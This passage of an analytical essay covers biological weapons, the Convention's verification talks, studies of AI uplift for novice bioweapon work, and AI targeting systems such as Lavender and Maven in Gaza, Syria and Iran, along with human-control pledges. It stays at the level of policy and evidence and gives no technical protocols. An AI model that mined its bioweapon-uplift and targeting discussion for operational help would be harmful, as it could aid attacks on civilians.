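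Western governments, despite their satellites, learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Koblentz reports that Pasechnik's information led British and American intelligence to double their estimate of the number of facilities.

Under Western pressure, President Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop its weapons work in May 1990. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, had a loophole added to the order to preserve funding, then withheld the order from the institutes' directors. Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but he too had trouble making the military dismantle it. Even a leader's sincere promise to end a weapons programme may therefore be unreliable if the leader doesn't control the laboratories.

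The Soviet case does not fit the usual picture of an arms race well. The Soviet Union sped up its biological weapons program after the United States stopped its own, either because Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating or because they saw a chance to get ahead. Alibek's account supports the first explanation, but he was only one official, and the two motives could easily have coexisted. The United States did not resume building biological weapons when it learned of the Soviet program. The violation did lasting damage to trust, because it was the largest known and came from one of the treaty's three depositary governments.

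### Today's accusations

The U.S. State Department (2025) makes accusations of very different strength against four countries.

| Country | American finding | Main evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | It never fully accounted for the Soviet programme, and it is renovating a former Soviet weapons site at Sergiyev Posad |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme | It can produce and genetically engineer biological agents, and has filed no declaration since 1990 |
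| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Military-linked institutions work on toxins and other research with possible weapons uses |
| China | Has done work with possible weapons uses | Military medical institutions study toxins, and China has never disclosed the programme it allegedly ran until at least the late 1980s |

All four governments deny having biological weapons. China says it has never developed any, and in 2015 North Korea invited American politicians to visit an institute that an outside analyst had linked to possible anthrax production. Russia accuses the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine deny. When Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate the accusation in November 2022, only China voted with it.

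The public evidence is too limited to settle most of this. Renovating a laboratory at Sergiyev Posad would look much the same from space whether its staff were making weapons or vaccines. Russia's refusal to open its old military sites is stronger evidence, because opening them would be an easy way to answer the accusation. The State Department finds it difficult to tell permitted from prohibited research in Iran, and does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

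The Convention also covers toxins. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, notes that European allies at the Munich Security Conference reported the use of epibatidine, a nerve toxin found in poison dart frogs. Those governments say the toxin killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, which Russia denies. If they are right, a state murdered one man with a banned toxin, which weakens the ban even though it has little to do with the military balance.

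The United States now suspects fewer countries of breaking the Convention. The State Department listed eight in 2002, including Cuba, Iraq, Libya and Syria, but none of those four appears in the 2025 findings. Koblentz had expected advances in biotechnology to spread these weapons to more dissatisfied states. The American lists are an imperfect measure, and Iraq dropped off them because it was invaded, but they don't show the wide spread he feared.

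### How an outbreak could make a crisis worse

Armies have natural disease outbreaks, so an outbreak during a crisis may be a coincidence. Suppose a large base has a 2 percent chance each month of a natural outbreak that looks suspicious, and a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that looks the same. An outbreak then has about a 5 percent chance of being an attack. If a crisis leads the government to raise its estimate of the monthly chance of attack to 2 percent, the same outbreak looks about 50 percent likely to be deliberate, even though the medical evidence is unchanged.

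Leaders would at least have more time to respond to an outbreak than to a missile warning. An outbreak develops over days or weeks, and doctors can treat the sick while scientists look for the cause. But scientists may not find it. American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident, although they concluded in 2021 that it was not a biological weapon. In March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan. These claims did not lead to war, but China and the United States were not in a military crisis at the time.

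A state might also secretly use disease before a war to slow an opponent's mobilisation. Koblentz suggests that it could choose an illness that disables people without killing them, hoping to avoid a nuclear reply. The attack could still provoke one, because the victim's doctors would not know at first how many people would die, and its leaders might see the outbreak as the start of a much larger attack.

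These fears matter for crisis stability because some nuclear-armed states leave open a nuclear response to biological threats. India reserves the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy uses any weapon of mass destruction against Russia or its allies. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but may review that promise if biological threats make it necessary. A mistake about the origin of a disease could therefore lead to the first use of nuclear weapons.

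The threat of retaliation may still deter a state that expects to be identified. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from a secret attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. The attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation passes 20 percent, so even uncertain attribution can deter. However, a government would want to be far more than 20 percent sure of the attacker's identity before using nuclear weapons. The chance of retaliation therefore depends on how often the evidence becomes strong enough for the victim to act.

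Identifying who carried out a biological attack can take years. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Some officials and commentators pointed to Iraq. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American army biodefence scientist, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

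Koblentz worries that a third party could exploit such doubts to start a "catalytic war", for example by attacking American forces in the Middle East and planting clues that implicate another state. No one is known to have tried this with disease. It would also be risky for the third party, since the victim might eventually find out who was responsible.

Fear of an untraceable attack can also encourage a government to strike first with conventional weapons. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some officials doubted the intelligence, but President Clinton's national security adviser asked what they would say if they spared the factory and nerve gas then killed people in New York. Sudan denied the charge, and the United States never publicly proved it. Such strikes still concern governments. In August 2026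 Iran submitted a paper on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events (2026), which covers meetings of the Convention's members.

### Can biological weapons deter?

The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that biological weapons could give small states a deterrent, as nuclear weapons do for large states. A state that could not afford a nuclear programme could still discourage great powers from attacking it by threatening terrible damage.

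Koblentz replies that such a threat is hard to make believable without weakening it. Suppose a retaliatory attack has an even chance of working and would do 100 units of harm if it did. An enemy who knew about it would expect to lose 50. If the owner reveals what the weapon is to prove that it exists, the enemy can prepare vaccines and drugs. If these prevent 80 percent of the harm, the expected loss falls to 10. If the owner reveals nothing, the weapon keeps its full effect but the enemy has no reason to be deterred.

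During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads, and had authorised their commanders to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States learned of this arrangement only in 1995, so it could not have deterred them during the war. North Korea reportedly made a similar mistake in the late 1960s, when it acted aggressively because it expected its new chemical and biological weapons to restrain the United States, which did not know about them.

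The 2003 invasion of Iraq is strong evidence that a vague suspicion of biological weapons is not enough to deter an attack, although Martin's supporters could argue that it might be. American leaders believed that Iraq had biological weapons, vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers against smallpox, and invaded anyway. The suspected weapons were one of their main reasons for going to war.

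### Defences that make an attack pointless

Vaccines can protect people before an attack, which no defence against a nuclear explosion can do. Most infections take several days to cause symptoms, so doctors who recognise an attack early may be able to treat people before they become seriously ill. Air filters in buildings work regardless of the germ. An attacker who expects such measures to prevent most of the harm, and expects investigators to find the culprit, has little reason to attack.

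Synthetic biology helps defenders against biological weapons. Koblentz wrote in 2003 that developing a new vaccine typically took eight to ten years, while turning a germ into a weapon took two or three. In 2020, regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Cheap sequencing also lets laboratories compare outbreak samples with known strains, which can sometimes show where a germ came from. These gains depend on governments paying for factories, stockpiles and hospitals even in years without an outbreak or attack.

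Defence can still alarm a rival. A state planning a biological attack would want to vaccinate its own troops first, so a sudden vaccination campaign in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Missile defence creates a similar problem, but this one is easier to remedy because a state can share vaccines and disease data with its rivals without weakening its own protection. In *Living Weapons*, Koblentz (2009) lists four conditions for reducing the threat: better defences, reliable detection of weapons programmes, limits on the spread of materials and expertise, and stronger norms.

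### How the National Academies judge biological threats

The US Defense Department asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a way to decide which uses of synthetic biology deserve most concern. Their report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), uses four factors.

| Factor | What raises the level of concern |
|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | The technique is easy, cheap or improving quickly |
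| Usability as a weapon | The result could do great harm in a fairly predictable way |
| Requirements of actors | A small group with modest skills and resources could manage it |
| Potential for mitigation | Defenders would struggle to prevent, recognise, trace or treat an attack |

The committee judged each capability on all four factors and then ranked it against the others, without calculating a score. Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018) describes one capability involving microbes that live in the human body. It raised medium-high concern for the technology and high for mitigation. The other two factors limited the concern, because introduced microbes seldom persist and the work would take great expertise. Averaging the four factors would have obscured the reason for concern, that existing defences might not recognise the attack.

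The committee was most concerned about three capabilities: re-creating known dangerous viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and using microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body. It ranked creating entirely new pathogens near the bottom of its concerns because they were so hard to design. It also warned that lists of dangerous germs would not be enough to control the risk, since they might not include a new threat.

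The framework explains why a capability is worrying better than the IFSH scores do, but it measures danger to the United States, not stability. It has no factor for how American defensive work looks to Russia or China. A capability that ranks low because it is almost useless as a weapon could still feed an arms race if each side believed the other was close to mastering it.

### What AI adds

AI could help people make biological weapons by giving unskilled people expert advice and skilled people better design tools. The evidence from 2025 is stronger on AI's knowledge than on practical results. In a test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own fields. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stricter safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their newest models would help a novice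 make a biological weapon.

The research group Active Site then tested whether such help made a difference in a real laboratory. It gave 153 novices a series of tasks and randomly chose some to use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Today's models are also much more capable than those it tested.

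Lack of practical skill has been an obstacle in the past. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s and harmed nobody, because it had used harmless versions by mistake. An AI adviser might help a group like this notice its errors. A state with trained scientists needs such advice less and has more to gain from design tools.

Those tools are improving quickly. In March 2025 another National Academies committee concluded that AI could design simple biological molecules but not a new virus. By September, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used AI to design working viruses, so the committee's general conclusion no longer held. These viruses infect only bacteria, and designing ones that infect people is much harder.

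Suspicion that a rival is using AI to develop biological weapons may affect relations between states sooner than anything AI helps to make. The State Department writes that China is "probably" capable of using publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons. That is true of almost any country with competent biologists. The Washington Times (2025) reported the finding as China "using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", a much stronger claim. A Chinese planner reading American documents and newspapers could likewise infer from American capability that the United States is using AI for such work.

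### Where the Convention's verification talks stand

Members of the Convention spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said its inspections would be too weak to catch cheats but intrusive enough to expose military and commercial secrets. Supporters of verification reply that even a small chance of detection would deter many states. The earlier arithmetic about retaliation supports this argument, provided that getting caught has serious consequences. Koblentz doubts that the risk of detection would stop a government already determined to use force.

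Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a Working Group to cover seven topics. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists them, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and help for states under attack. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and scheduled further sessions for 2026.

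Delegates were close to agreement by the end of the August session. They highlight agreed text in green, and the Convention's small secretariat counted 93.5 percent of the draft as green or yellow (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). They had settled almost all of the disputed points about verification, but these concerned what future discussions should cover. Agreement would give the Convention a process for discussing verification and a body to review new science, but no inspectors.

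UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the group's last session before its mandate expires for December 7 to 11, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates are already wondering whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of suspected attacks, but it would do little about secret programmes whose weapons are never used.

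In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to verify the Biological Weapons Convention with AI. When American officials presented the idea to other members that December, many aspects were still unresolved, according to CBW Events (2025). Software could search research papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of weapons work, but if violations are rare, it could produce more false alarms than correct ones, as a missile-warning system can. Suppose ten of the world's laboratories are breaking the rules and 10,000 are not. A system that caught 90 percent of the violators and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would flag nine violators and 100 innocent laboratories. Without inspectors whom both sides trusted to check the results, each government would probably believe the accusations against its rivals and dismiss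 those against itself.

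## Can these weapons be used within humanitarian principles?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright, so using one is unlawful however much care an army takes. States have not agreed to ban armed drones, hypersonic missiles or AI targeting software. Whether an army uses these lawfully depends on what it attacks, who is nearby and how well its officers check the target.

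*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), examines these questions for autonomous weapons. The ICRC promotes the laws of war and is an authority on them, but it is also a party to the debate because it wants a treaty limiting such weapons.

### Drones over a road

Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to patrol the road out of a besieged town for two hours. Each drone will dive at anything its software identifies as an enemy army truck, without a human approving the attack.

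Distinction is hard here because the enemy carries troops in ordinary utility trucks, and families are fleeing in similar ones. The ICRC considers the risk of hitting civilians high in such a case. Software that recognises an enemy submarine by its sonar signature is much less likely to attack a merchant ship. A submarine is also military by nature, whereas a bus used by an army becomes a civilian object again when the soldiers stop using it, even though the drone's description of it would stay the same.

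People can gain or lose legal protection from attack within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Governments don't even agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France interpret it as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. Protection can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain stays protected, but one who steals them for the enemy loses protection for as long as the theft lasts.

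The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. An army that used large numbers of autonomous weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury might also violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

Proportionality requires someone to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Software can help estimate the harm by counting the people near a truck and calculating how far fragments will fly. It is less useful for judging the advantage, because destroying the same truck may matter a great deal on the eve of an attack and hardly at all a day later. The commander also doesn't know when or where each drone will strike, so he or she has to judge before launch whether a strike would be acceptable anywhere on the road, including beside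 a bread queue.

Governments disagree about how much of a battle to count when judging the military advantage of an attack. Under the ICRC's interpretation, an army that sends drones against several radars to breach one air-defence system may consider what each strike contributes to that goal. If the army sends the drones after unrelated trucks, the advantage of each strike has to justify the harm that strike does to civilians.

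Precaution includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If refugees reach the road after 40 minutes, an officer watching live video could stop the drones unless the enemy has jammed the radio link. The ICRC says a weapon that nobody can recall must be able to destroy or disable itself. It also says that speed does not excuse skipping a human check, and that the law may require the commander to use a slower weapon if it would allow one.

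The ban on unnecessary suffering concerns what a weapon does to the body, so the software controlling the weapon makes little difference. An autonomous drone with an ordinary explosive charge causes the same kind of injuries as one flown by a person. The rule matters more for directed-energy weapons. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them, but still allowed armies to use lasers against equipment.

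### Why a contagious germ always fails

The same drones could satisfy the principle of distinction if the commander sent them against tanks in an empty desert. A contagious germ would violate it anywhere, because the law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit. If an attacker infected one soldier in a barracks and each patient infected two more people, the tenth round of infection alone would add 1,024 cases, and the attacker couldn't control who caught the disease.

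Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so its effects are easier to limit, although the wind carried it over part of Sverdlovsk. The Convention bans anthrax weapons whether or not their effects can be limited.

Some autonomous weapons could also be indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC puts a weapon in this class if its users can't understand or predict what it will attack. It thinks this would probably include weapons that keep learning after launch and some complex swarms.

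### The case that machines could spare civilians

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger and does not need to shoot first to protect itself. It can also combine data from many sensors and record crimes by its own side. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserved dignity and respect. He favoured a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet a high standard.

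Later defenders of military AI emphasize information more. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that look for passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they find either.

A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve each target. American diplomats have argued that existing law is enough, because it binds the people who use a weapon and does not require the weapon to make legal judgements. Under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, its AI should also be reliable and traceable, and people should be able to switch it off.

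Arkin's argument is strongest in the case of a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. But that soldier has to judge a stranger's intentions at close range, which the ICRC thinks is what machines do worst. The argument is weaker for officers who plan air strikes from an office, because they seldom fear for their own lives. Many of their mistakes come from bad information, and a machine may be given the same information.

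### The case against

Targeting software can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data from forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Its users may not notice the error, because they can't fully inspect how the model reached its answer.

Ambiguous evidence is a problem even in familiar terrain. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, describes a hypothetical case in which software flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go. The trucks could be supplying a weapons store or a food bank. If the people who labelled the training data mostly saw such places as weapons stores, the software will repeat their bias.

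When fighters are rare, civilians also make up a larger share of the people flagged by targeting software, just as false alarms make up a larger share of missile warnings when real attacks are rare. Suppose a town has 2,000 fighters among 100,000 adults, and software flags 90 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of everyone else. Its list will contain 1,800 fighters and 1,960 civilians.

Autonomous weapons could also create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held to account for a wrongful death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that the programmer may not have intended the killing, the commander may have been unable to foresee it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. The ICRC answers that a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable. This establishes who has the duty, but that person may still not be convicted, because war crimes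 generally require intent or recklessness.

Militaries assigned little blame for mistaken strikes even before AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The United States brought no criminal charges over either. Autonomy would make blame harder to assign.

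Critics also fear losing human restraint, which accuracy scores don't measure. A soldier may spare a lawful target out of pity, or hold fire because something looks odd. Arkin can fairly reply that soldiers also kill out of revenge.

### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC would permit some autonomous weapons and ban others.

| System | Main difficulty | ICRC position |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic gun against incoming missiles | Small if civilians are absent and the crew can stop it | Permit, with limits |
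| Drones that hunt tanks or radars | Civilians may be nearby | Permit only where civilians are absent, with limits on area, duration and number of strikes |
| Drones that hunt borrowed civilian trucks | Civilians drive the same trucks | Prohibit |
| Drones that hunt people | Surrender, injury and civilian status depend on context | Prohibit |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Users cannot direct or limit them | Prohibit |
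| Software that proposes targets to officers | People may approve bad proposals | Not covered by these proposals |

The draft rules that governments were discussing in August 2026 included neither the ban on hunting people nor the limit to targets that are military by nature, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The distinction between people and equipment is practical, because a tank is much easier to recognise than a fighter out of uniform. But it does not fully solve the problem of surrender, since a tank's crew can surrender too. The last row of the table is a bigger gap, because the best-documented disputes about AI and civilian deaths concern decision-support systems, which propose targets for people to approve.

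### Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man, although a sample had shown that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. The system could mark police and rescue workers by mistake because their communications resembled those of militants.

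The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, a system that helps propose buildings and other sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that such technology had produced 100 targets in a day, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

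If the officers' figures are right, some 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Outsiders can't check this without the list or the sample, and they don't know how many of those people the military attacked. They also can't separate the software's effect on civilian deaths from that of the rules on how many such deaths were acceptable. The officers said commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. Under such a rule, even a perfectly accurate list would have led to many civilian deaths.

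### Somalia and Syria

The American programme behind the Maven Smart System was in use years before most people knew. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book about the programme to describe its part in the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three men who, by the survivor's account, were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

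The software apparently detected the vehicle correctly. But detecting a vehicle is much easier than knowing who is in it, and a commander in the middle of a raid may not distinguish between the two.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that Maven made strikes safer. This fairly challenges claims of greater precision, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so nobody outside the government can compare strikes with and without it.

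### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolgirls. The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, according to Just Security.

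Many people blamed AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials had said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

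*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the error probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have revealed the school. Albergotti suggests that AI would probably not have made this mistake.

That is plausible, but later reports give less reason for optimism. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the military had missed the analyst's note and that its computer systems did not share information. The targeting platform also contained alerts about old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN officials had bypassed repeated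 warnings to re-verify that intelligence for the sake of "expediency". A better warning would therefore not have helped these officials.

Weighing the expected harm would not have saved the school either, because planners who believed the building was military would have expected few civilian deaths and judged the strike proportionate. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also concludes that the failure was one of precaution.

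The Pentagon does not seem to have released its findings. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the failures went back years and involved several layers. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Without the findings, outsiders can't tell what Maven showed the people who approved the strike.

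### When does approval amount to control?

Since 2013, campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but these cases suggest that such control requires much the same things as human control over nuclear warning: evidence whose source and age are clear, time to question it, and freedom to refuse. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

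Time is the easiest of these conditions to measure. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve them all in under six hours. At half an hour each, the work would take 500 hours, so finishing it in a day would require more than 60 officers working eight-hour shifts. A military that speeds up target selection without adding reviewers has reduced human control, even if a person still approves every strike.

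### How civilian harm bears on stability

Favaro and colleagues raise the possibility that sparing civilians could make force easier to choose. *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (Robert Johns and Graeme Davies, 2019) supports part of this argument. In its four survey experiments in the United States and Britain, support for using force was consistently lower when more foreign civilians died. Weapons that seem likely to kill fewer civilians should therefore meet less public opposition, but the experiments don't show that any government has gone to war because its weapons were precise.

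Greater precision may not reduce total harm. If software halves the civilian deaths per strike but the military carries out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50 percent.

Attacks on satellite services can affect civilians far from the fighting. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, its hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. Customers across Europe lost their internet connections, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept running, and Germany did not treat the incident as an act of war. Destroying navigation satellites could do far more damage, since ships, ambulances and power grids rely on their signals. No country has done this in a war, so it is unclear how governments would respond.

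The best evidence that harming civilians leads to more violence comes from a war already under way. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra and colleagues compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. A typical incident in which international forces killed civilians led to about six more insurgent attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

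Evidence that civilian harm draws in other states is weaker. Russian crimes in Ukraine probably increased Western military aid, but Western governments also had strategic reasons to send it. Outrage can also shorten a war. In 1996 Israeli shells killed more than 100 civilians sheltering at a United Nations post in Qana, Lebanon, and the outcry helped bring about a ceasefire within ten days.

None of this evidence concerns nuclear weapons. The way the mistake in the Minab strike happened may be more relevant to them than the outrage the strike caused. If an old entry in a target list described a Chinese missile base as purely conventional when it also oversaw nuclear brigades, an officer hurrying through a thousand targets could unknowingly approve an attack on China's nuclear forces.

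## What limits have states agreed, and could they work?

The officer in that example would be less likely to make the mistake if China and the United States had agreed which bases and command posts to leave alone. Such an agreement restricts how a military uses its weapons. The best-known nuclear treaties instead capped how many weapons each side had, and a cap would be very hard to apply to software.

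### Why states can count missiles but not software

A missile takes months to build, has no civilian use and is hard to hide. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to defeat them, because covers hid their design.

Suppose two rivals agree that each may have 500 drones that can attack without human approval, and one of them owns 5,000 physically identical drones. An inspector can't tell by counting them whether the owner is cheating, because only the software determines which ones can attack without approval. Checking the software would show only what was installed that day. The owner could load an approved version before the visit and replace it afterwards, whereas it couldn't get rid of 100 illegal missiles overnight.

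States also have reason to keep the software secret, because anyone who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise the tank. Perry World House cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which argues that the main obstacle to arms control in general is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it puts the state in danger. With AI, inspectors might also have to search private companies, which use much of the same software for ordinary business.

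Cryptography could solve part of the problem. A hash is a short code computed from a program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. Rivals could exchange hashes and later confirm that a drone still ran the declared software, without reading the software itself. But a matching hash doesn't show that the software is harmless, or that the owner has no second version on another computer. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking individual attacks instead of software. Each military would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's order, and share only the record's hash. If someone later alleged that no person had been in control, investigators could open the record and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. This might settle an argument about a border clash, but investigators could check the record only after the attack.

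### Four things to limit besides numbers

| What the agreement limits | Example | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A use | No AI may order a nuclear launch | Probably only through a leak or a defector |
| A target | No one may attack warning satellites with any weapon | The satellite stops working, though the cause may be unclear |
| A behaviour | No anti-satellite tests that leave debris | Radars and telescopes track the debris |
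| Information shared | Each side gives notice of missile tests | Sensors detect a launch that nobody announced |

Most recent pledges on AI limit how it is used, which is the hardest kind of limit for outsiders to check. The best recent example of a limit on behaviour is the United States' promise in April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to do the same. China and Russia voted against. Anyone with a good radar can check compliance, but the promise doesn't stop a state from owning the missiles.

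### Pledges on human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither statement is legally binding, and Russia did not join either one.

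The 2024 wording covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 wording also covers what helps to inform it, such as warning data and advice. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. That is compatible with the 2024 statement but may not be compatible with the 2022 one, depending on what counts as "critical" and as "control". The three governments did not define either term.

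Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They probably don't want one anyway, so they give up little by making these pledges and may well keep them, even though nobody can check.

### How governments voted at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted three nonbinding resolutions on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the votes.

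| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in the military generally | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

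In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the text on AI in nuclear command. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) gives their reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss it among themselves first, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan also abstained, arguing that the text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run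 those systems and how much they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents also wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

The Western objection has some basis. The resolution mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament and risk reduction, although AI could also find faulty sensors and keep communications open. But it asks for human oversight of those uses rather than a ban, and Britain and France had already promised similar oversight. India abstained too, yet Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same commitment to human judgement in India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament. The votes therefore make governments look more divided over human control than they are, and their larger disagreement is about who may set the rules.

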